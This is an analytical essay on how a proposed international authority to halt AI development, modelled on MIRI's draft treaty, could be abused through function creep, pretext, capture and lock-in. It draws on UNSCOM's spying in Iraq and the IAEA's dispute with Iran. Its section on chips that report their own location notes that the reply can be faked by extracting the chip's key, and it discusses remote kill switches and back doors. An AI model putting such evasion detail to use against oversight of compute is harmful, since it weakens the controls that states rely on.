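# How an international authority to halt AI development could be abused

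## What powers the authority would have

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international authority to halt AI development, but no government has yet set one up. It would enforce a halt of years or decades on training AI models above an agreed size. The main reason for wanting one is fear of superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which many researchers doubt anyone could control. A halt works only if every country keeps to it, so the authority and the national agencies that carry out its rules would need to find the world's AI hardware, inspect the buildings that house it, forbid some computing and some research, and punish anyone who broke the rules. Governments could use each of those powers for other purposes.

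In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Nautilus). The laboratories carried on, and later proposals have focused on enforcement. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains fifteen draft treaty articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

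### Why chips are the point of control

Models become more capable through better algorithms and more compute, which means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Unlike an algorithm, compute can't be emailed or memorised. A training run, the computation that produces a model, takes place on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 that companies install by the thousand. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a data centre larger than Central Park. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can see the transmission lines that carry that much power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as about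 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power by the number of H100s needed to match it.

Few firms make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and shipping one of its machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips if they agreed to.

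Some chips would escape the authority's control. China has an emerging chip industry, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into the country. Improving algorithms are a bigger difficulty. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the size of the cluster that inspectors must watch has to shrink at the same pace. A limit of 16 chips would fall below a single chip by the end of the third year, which is why a plan that starts with hardware ends up restricting research as well.

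### The powers in the MIRI draft

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking. Above that a developer needs approval, and above 10^24 FLOP each state must forbid the run altogether. A stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two main limits, on the assumption that the chips use low-precision arithmetic and achieve half their maximum speed:

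| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | about 28 hours |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | about 12 days |
| 100 | about 28 hours | about 117 days |
| 16 | about 7 days | about 2 years |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the limit would allow. If the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra were no faster than H100s, four months on 100,000 of them comes to roughly a thousand times the limit, by the arithmetic in the table. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a successor on anything like that scale.

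Under the draft, a developer planning a training run between the two limits must report all its training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP, to a new international staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Training may start only after inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors may refuse, and Article IV does not limit their grounds for doing so. The inspectors must also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The safeguards in this article mostly protect secrets: the technical body's staff view data under supervision, the site logs their access, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. It can also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit.

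The rules on hardware are broader than the rules on training because they cover chips that nobody has misused. Within 120 days, each state would have to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of equipment at 2025 prices, into declared sites. It would register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners would have to accept continuous verification so that other parties could check that the agreement was being kept. Article VII mentions resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, and possibly mechanisms on the chips, including a switch that would let the governing council disable them remotely. If the technical body judged that its methods couldn't rule out forbidden use, operators would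 have to power the chips down. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, might admit foreign inspectors less freely.

The same system would cover chip factories. The technical body would coordinate their monitoring, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. Sales between member states would be approved by default, while sales to non-members would be denied by default, giving those states a strong reason to join even if they don't fear superintelligence.

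By its terms, the agreement restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications remain unrestricted. However, a division of the technical body interprets that wording and can change the research categories, subject to a veto by the council. Once it classes a line of research as prohibited, states must stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the authority could monitor researchers' employment and place auditors inside selected organisations.

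When one state suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The council must approve the request unanimously. The host state then has 24 hours to grant access, has a say in choosing the inspectors, and need not accept more than 20 such visits a year. For a proven violation, the council can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI facilities.

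Protective Actions, under Article XII, carry more conditions than any other power. They must be necessary and proportionate, a last resort outside emergencies, and accompanied by a public statement of their purpose and the conditions for ending them. But a single member state may begin one on "credible evidence" without a prior vote, and the council reviews it for compliance. Article II makes that evidence easier to find, because unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore need not prove what the developer intended.

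### Who would hold the powers

The governing Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would appoint the body's Director-General, who could act alone in urgent cases to change the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would last thirty days. Other states could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. An amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed to it.

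A larger council could hold the same powers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains nearly the same limits on training and chips but gives the council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the membership elects. Most of the council's decisions need a majority, and a yearly conference in which every state has one vote sets overall policy. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it can respond faster and reflects who holds power over AI.

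Under either draft, the international staff would do only part of the work. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, national regulators and police find the chips, using compulsory declarations, manufacturers' sales records, interviews with technicians, and sting operations against smugglers. A domestic agency in each country keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas and imposes penalties. The technical body has no intelligence service and depends on what governments choose to tell it. It must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. National armed forces would carry out any strike. Rules that bind the international staff would therefore do little to stop a national police force from using its chip register for other purposes.

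### Milder proposals, and who supports them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that both the United States and China would have to want the pause, and that governments would still have to register and check the old chips until the new ones replaced them. The plan would therefore reduce monitoring in the long run, but not at the start. The power to approve models would remain throughout, because manufacturers could set the new chips to run only approved ones.

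The other milder proposal is much less detailed, though it has far more political weight. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). It urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή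 εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), so the call would not halt AI development even if it fully succeeded.

None of these bodies exists. The leaders' call is not binding and sets up no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). InfoCom reports that Støre has nonetheless asked for more involvement from the G7 and from Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

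Some support comes from the industry. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide effort to slow development. It also reports that executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft echoed the concern, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as unfounded. Later that month Amodei proposed to a UN Security Council meeting that states develop systems for evaluating frontier AI and verifying agreements about it, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Verification thus has much broader backing than a treaty like MIRI's, for which Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will does not yet exist.

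### Four kinds of abuse

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement "could be misused for authoritarian abuse". They name centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, though they consider the present AI race the greater authoritarian danger. The misuse could take several forms, which call for different remedies.

- Function creep is the use of a power or a set of records for purposes other than the one for which it was granted. A government might collect researchers' employment records to enforce the research ban and then search them for political opponents.

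- A pretext is a stated safety or security reason that hides another motive. A state might bomb a rival's data centre over an alleged training run when it really wants to weaken the rival's economy. Article XII forbids using Protective Actions as a "pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives".

- Capture is control of an authority by one of its members, or by those it is meant to regulate. Large AI companies might write the licensing rules so that no newcomer could meet them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, suspects something close to this already, and told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so prevent competition.

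- Lock-in is a state of affairs in which those who hold power can no longer be removed or reformed. The two founding members of the council might block every amendment that would dilute their control, while any state that tried to leave would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, as Article XV requires.

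## International inspections used for spying and attack

The right to enter data centres and read chip records is probably the power in the MIRI draft that is easiest to misuse unnoticed, because a spying inspector does much the same things as an honest one. An inspector who lawfully enters to count chips and check what they are running also sees where the power enters the building, how the cooling works, where the guards stand and how the network connects to the outside. The inspector may also learn from screens, logs and cabling who the customers are and which of them are military. With enough access, the inspector, or a device the inspector installs, could copy model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and nearly all that a thief needs to run it. If the inspector also reports to a government, that government can steal the model, sabotage the cooling, or add the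 building to a list of targets. The host may notice nothing until the damage happens, perhaps years later.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires some of this exposure. Under Article IV, a developer running a monitored training run must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished model. Read literally, Article X's duty to share everything with the two founding governments would send an Indian or French company's model to Washington and Beijing. But Article XIII, on testing, bars states from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, and the draft does not specify which article prevails.

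The chip register, which would also record how the chips in each cluster are connected, is sensitive too. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into declared sites partly because consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". They are concerned with cheating, but the register would be just as useful in a war about something else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly warns that facts as basic as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

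### UNSCOM in Iraq

American intelligence services have used a United Nations inspection body in this way before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. The United Nations (2000) later acknowledged, when planning a successor, that UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid. Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* that UNSCOM had nevertheless destroyed or accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions.

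The United States eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM in two operations, according to reports in early 1999. UNSCOM's leaders knew about one, code-named Shake the Tree, in which inspectors carried commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqi officials used to keep weapons hidden. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 and 1997 the intercepts were carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. This operation was arguably within UNSCOM's mandate, but the Iraqis who hid the weapons also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the intercepts were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. Gellman (1999), writing in the Washington Post on 6 January, cited confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan who said Annan believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American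 efforts to undermine the regime. The next day, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work.

The other operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the Post on 2 March, is closer to what could happen in a data centre. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi arms plants and laboratories, eventually more than 300 of them, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could intercept the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwave beams travel in narrow lines from hilltop to hilltop, which makes them hard to intercept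 from aircraft or satellites, but the camera system provided a legitimate reason to put relay stations near them.

The messages were ordinary military traffic. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi corps, but American military planners valued the material. Officials in Washington had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms control, and judged discovery unlikely. They wanted a source that would survive if UNSCOM changed or closed. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran, and Britain intercepted the agent's message. In May 1997 British intelligence asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation but did not get one.

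The evidence for the two operations differs in strength. The US government confirmed Shake the Tree in January 1999. The story of the hidden antennas came from anonymous officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found anything odd. Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, had told reporters in January that his team were "absolutely not" spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). In private, associates told Gellman, Butler said that if the story was true, both chairmen had been "played for suckers". American spokesmen, who had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, declined to repeat the denial. The White House said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS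 News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

The inspectors had already lost their access to Iraq when detailed reports of the eavesdropping appeared, so the spying may not have been the cause. Butler withdrew them on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the media-criticism group FAIR has corrected newspapers that said Iraq expelled them. Iraq responded to the strikes by refusing to let UNSCOM return, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). Still, Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of espionage for years, and the reports made it much harder to argue that the same organisation should go back. The Arms Control Association judged that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

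The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Its organisational plan dealt with the weaknesses one by one:

- Most staff would be UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. The chairman could accept experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances.
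- A division of UNMOVIC would itself install and maintain all monitoring equipment.
- Governments could give intelligence to UNMOVIC, through the chairman or a single office, but would get none in return. The plan required that the flow be "one-way only".

Amorim's panel had recommended much of this in March 1999. One of its members was Charles Duelfer, the American deputy head of UNSCOM. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the antennas. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

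The new rules could not make Iraq trust the inspectors quickly. UNMOVIC did not begin inspections there until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left and only four months before the American-led invasion.

### The IAEA and Iran

The main complaint in Iran is that inspections prepared the way for an attack. Under safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep declared nuclear material out of weapons. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

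Iranian officials saw the finding as a pretext for the war. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied on CNN that month that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. His reply was fair, since the board had found that Iran failed to account for its nuclear activities, which is a much weaker charge. The finding came before the strikes, but that doesn't show that the board acted to justify them or that Israel would have held back without it.

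In June 2025 Iranian state media made a more specific accusation, reporting that documents taken from Israel showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed. This remains an allegation from one side in the war. Inspectors can also be spied on. In a report issued shortly before the strikes, the agency accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's confidential documents.

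Other Iranian objections don't depend on any leak. Tehran says new inspections are meant to find out how much damage the bombs did, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. Whatever the agency intends, an inspector's report on a bombed site would help the attacker decide whether to bomb it again. Iran's mission in Vienna has also complained that Grossi's public remarks supply material to hostile governments, in a memorandum published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران*. The attackers didn't need inspectors to find the main plants, though, because Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for well over a decade. Inspections could add detail about the layout and contents of the buildings.

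Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation, and inspectors left the country on 4 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. The agreement collapsed in November, after the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand a prompt account of Iran's uranium and its bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

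Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but by November 2026 they still could not enter the other sites. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, proposed that inspectors return gradually, and said they urgently needed access. Iran replied that inspections could not restart while the United States was threatening to attack again, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Russia and China joined Iran in asking for guarantees against further strikes. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

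The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that material is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. None of this proves that Iran has diverted any nuclear material.

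A halt on AI could fail in the same way. If a state registered its chips honestly and then lost a data centre to an air strike, it would have good reason to scatter its remaining chips and stop reporting their locations. Chips are much easier to move than an enrichment plant. But Article V forbids hiding chip clusters, and other governments would probably read the concealment as evidence of a secret training run, which could then be used to justify a second strike even if the first was unjustified.

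### Chips that report their own location

If chips could report their own position, fewer inspectors would need to enter the buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. Servers around the world send messages to the chip, which signs its replies with a secret key, and the servers measure how long each reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The method only needs to reveal a rough location. However, anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply from somewhere else, and the owner has to trust that the chip isn't sending anything more.

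On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips to be tracked, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Its announcement contained no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer argued a few days later that building in a kill switch would help hackers.

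The back door was only an allegation, but American policymakers were indeed interested in tracking chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification that July. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The American proposals were meant to stop smuggling, largely to China, and China had no part in designing them, so it is unsurprising that Chinese officials saw a foreign government intruding on Chinese data centres.

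Under an international halt, the controls on chips could go well beyond checking where they are. Scher and colleagues mention possible mutual kill switches, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters if either country left the agreement. Anyone who stole or secretly copied such a switch could disable a country's AI without bombing it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that it had no secret back doors. Experts disagree about what it would take to develop hardware checks that rival states could rely on, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled UNSCOM's relay stations and still missed an antenna. A few extra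 circuits among the tens of billions of transistors on an AI chip would be far harder to spot.

### Espionage as a method of verification

Much of the spying that UNSCOM's critics objected to would be a normal part of the MIRI system. Article X encourages governments to use "national technical means", an old arms-control term that usually referred to satellites. The draft's definition also covers cyber and signals intelligence, so an American officer who broke into a Chinese network and found an undeclared cluster might be doing what the agreement encourages. Members may not interfere with one another's technical means when governments use them lawfully to check compliance, and it is unclear whether a data centre that blocked a foreign hacker would break that rule.

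The abuse would begin when the officer's government used the same access for something else, such as stealing a model or planning an unrelated attack. The two uses are technically hard to separate because one intrusion can serve both. The draft has the technical body send information to Washington and Beijing to support verification, but provides no way to check how either government uses it. The technical body must send everything back, which reverses the reform that followed UNSCOM, when UNMOVIC was supposed to receive intelligence and give none back. Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against states that obstruct inspections, but they do not discuss the spying.

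Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence agencies because neither the United States nor China would accept another body's word that its rival had stopped. They also say that no international organisation has ever had a strong enough intelligence service. An authority that refused to work with spies would probably miss hidden data centres, and the halt would fail. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the plan's drawbacks.

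States have also accepted considerable exposure when their rivals were equally exposed. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, in effect a target list. They also shared flight data from missile tests, and the treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Each side knew the other could retaliate and thought that what it learned was worth what it revealed. By this reasoning, China might let American inspectors into its data centres because Chinese inspectors would have access to data centres in Virginia and Texas.

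That seems a good answer for the two founding powers, though inspecting data centres may require more access than inspecting missiles did. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the perimeter of former production sites and could weigh or scan departing vehicles, but could not enter the sites. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching the perimeter would be enough for AI chips.

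The argument is much weaker for everyone else. Iraq and Iran opened their sites without gaining any right to inspect American ones, and neither could deter an attack. Most members of the proposed coalition would be in a similar position, because they would submit their registers without getting the two founders' full access to everyone else's. In return, they would keep their access to chips and get some assurance that nobody was building superintelligence, which may be enough to justify joining. They might still resent the lighter inspection of sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that such differences could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair.

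## Chip monitoring that grows into surveillance of people

If a government must prove to other countries that it has no secret AI projects, it has to find out what its citizens are doing with their chips. Critics of a halt fear that this monitoring would spread from data centres to the people who use them. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

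Hodak was disagreeing with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who on the same panel had called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Hendrycks wants a fairly narrow pause. It would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years and something blunter was now necessary.

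A pause on those terms would start with monitoring a small number of very large buildings, but the monitoring might expand. Inspectors may need to know what each customer is doing inside the buildings, and better algorithms may make much smaller collections of chips dangerous.

### Uranium and chips

Defenders of chip controls often compare them to uranium controls. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) liken training a model to enriching uranium because both are slow and expensive, and both can lead to something useful or very dangerous. Governments and the IAEA track uranium from the mine to its disposal, using serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections. Sastry and colleagues think this system is part of the reason terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon. They also think chips might be easier to track in one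 respect, because some steps in chip production depend on one company, while at least six manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj rejects the comparison with uranium. In large quantities, uranium that still contains its fissile isotope has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it to the power station and stop there. Nobody needs to check how people use the electricity, because no use of it could turn the fuel into a bomb.

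AI chips have no equivalent of the power station. The chip is itself the general-purpose technology, so the same chip might analyse hospital scans one day and take part in a forbidden training run the next. An inspector has to learn something about what the user is doing to tell the difference. The blogger thedavidsj, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses and leave the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The blogger still supports some export controls and some checks on customers, and objects mainly to strict control of the global chip supply.

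This argument seems right about chips, but it probably overstates how many people the controls would reach at the start. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also think inspectors could tell frontier-scale computing from other work without intruding much. Future hardware might send a regulator only a single bit of information, showing whether a computation followed the rules, but that technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, and users would depend most on the inspectors' restraint in those early years.

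### The customers of a data centre

Many AI chips belong to cloud companies, which rent them out, so a record of what the chips are doing also shows what the companies' customers are doing. Sastry and colleagues warn that mandatory reports from cloud providers could reveal private information about people and companies. To limit the harm, they would check the identity only of customers who buy enormous amounts of computing. They cite a 2023 US executive order that called for such checks on foreign customers who rent enough to train a model with 10^26 operations. They say that much computing would cost at least $100 million, far more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford.

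The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs of 10^22 operations or more, a threshold ten thousand times lower. A ten-thousandth of $100 million is $10,000, and many university laboratories and start-ups could pay even several times that. They would all need the authority's approval for these runs, which it would monitor.

For now, the draft would leave alone people who only use existing models. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI research, the authority would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early. Each year of delay makes it more likely that the authority would have to watch ordinary users from its first day.

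*AI 2040: Plan A*, a rival proposal, shows what monitoring the use of chips might involve. Daniel Kokotajlo and the other forecasters of the AI Futures Project released this scenario in July 2026, and Astral Codex Ten announced it in *Introducing Plan A*. The plan would let AI improve slowly, under a ceiling agreed between the United States and China, and both governments would know where the chips are. Many readers called the plan an Orwellian dystopia.

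The main rebuttal is Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which compares the plan's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and prove that their premises are secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and few people outside the trade notice the rules. According to the post, chip rules would make the AI chip business one of the most tiresome in America to work in, without much effect on anyone's freedom. It adds that the Trump administration introduced bank-style identity checks on chip buyers and their customers in January 2026, and that hardly anybody complained.

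The comparison works well for factories and warehouses but is less reassuring for patients, because pharmacists also enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Police have used that database too, which is an example of function creep in the industry chosen to show that such rules are harmless. The US Drug Enforcement Administration used its own subpoenas to demand patients' records from Oregon's database, although Oregon law required a court order, and in 2017 a federal appeals court sided with the agency.

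The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly all the questions people ask AI systems and the answers they get, through optical taps, which copy the traffic in fibre-optic cables. The plan promises some consumers that nobody will store their queries, but the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A partial version covers up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run with no promise at all. If the world reached all three caps, the full promise would apply to about a millionth of the computing power. The plan also has no penalty for a government that breaks the promise, although it has elaborate penalties for a country that abandons the deal.

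One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that a government could strip the safeguards out of any other plan too. Both points are fair, but a government with taps already in place has much less to do than one that must install them. Astral Codex Ten answers that companies already read people's chats. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to report the killer's account to the police, and that the company's leaders had decided against it. But a company can at least withhold what it sees from the state, unless the state has its own copy.

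### How quickly the limit shrinks

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents has to fall threefold each year to give the same assurance. After *t* years it is 16 divided by 3 to the power *t*:

| Years at the historical rate | Largest cluster that could go unmonitored (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
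| 5 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.007 |

The limit drops below one H100 after about two and a half years. If a good gaming card has a third of an H100's useful computing power and an ordinary laptop has a hundredth, the limit would reach the gaming card after three and a half years and the laptop in under seven, well within a halt that might last decades.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention with that large an effect would immediately lower the limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

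The limit marks where monitoring begins. A cluster of 16 chips would still need about two years to complete the smallest forbidden training run, and so would a laptop in year seven. Nobody could quickly build superintelligence on such a laptop, but the authority could no longer say that it was monitoring all the hardware that mattered.

Scher and colleagues don't want this trend to lead to the monitoring of home computers. They doubt that anyone could do it, and say that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting research that makes algorithms more efficient, so that the limit can stay where it is. They present this restriction as an unwelcome necessity.

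To keep the limit above one H100 for twenty years, the restrictions on research would have to hold the yearly improvement to a factor of about 1.15, compared with 3 today. If they only halved the pace of progress, the limit would fall below one H100 after about five years instead of two and a half. Under the draft, the authority would in effect avoid monitoring hundreds of millions of computer owners by closely supervising the thousands or tens of thousands of people who could do the research. If some research escaped that supervision, the authority would have to accept less assurance or monitor smaller machines.

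Sastry and colleagues would accept the loss. They recommend exempting consumer hardware from the rules, though they admit that the line between it and AI chips may blur, for instance if someone learns to train models on many linked gaming cards. Society would use the time gained by the rules to prepare defences. They also point out that any given capability gets cheaper but the most advanced models get more expensive, so a few large companies that governments can regulate will probably keep building them. This helps little under a halt, which stops the most advanced models and tries to hold everyone below a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues also think defences would fail against at least one new technology, so an authority that shared their view would find it hard to exempt laptops.

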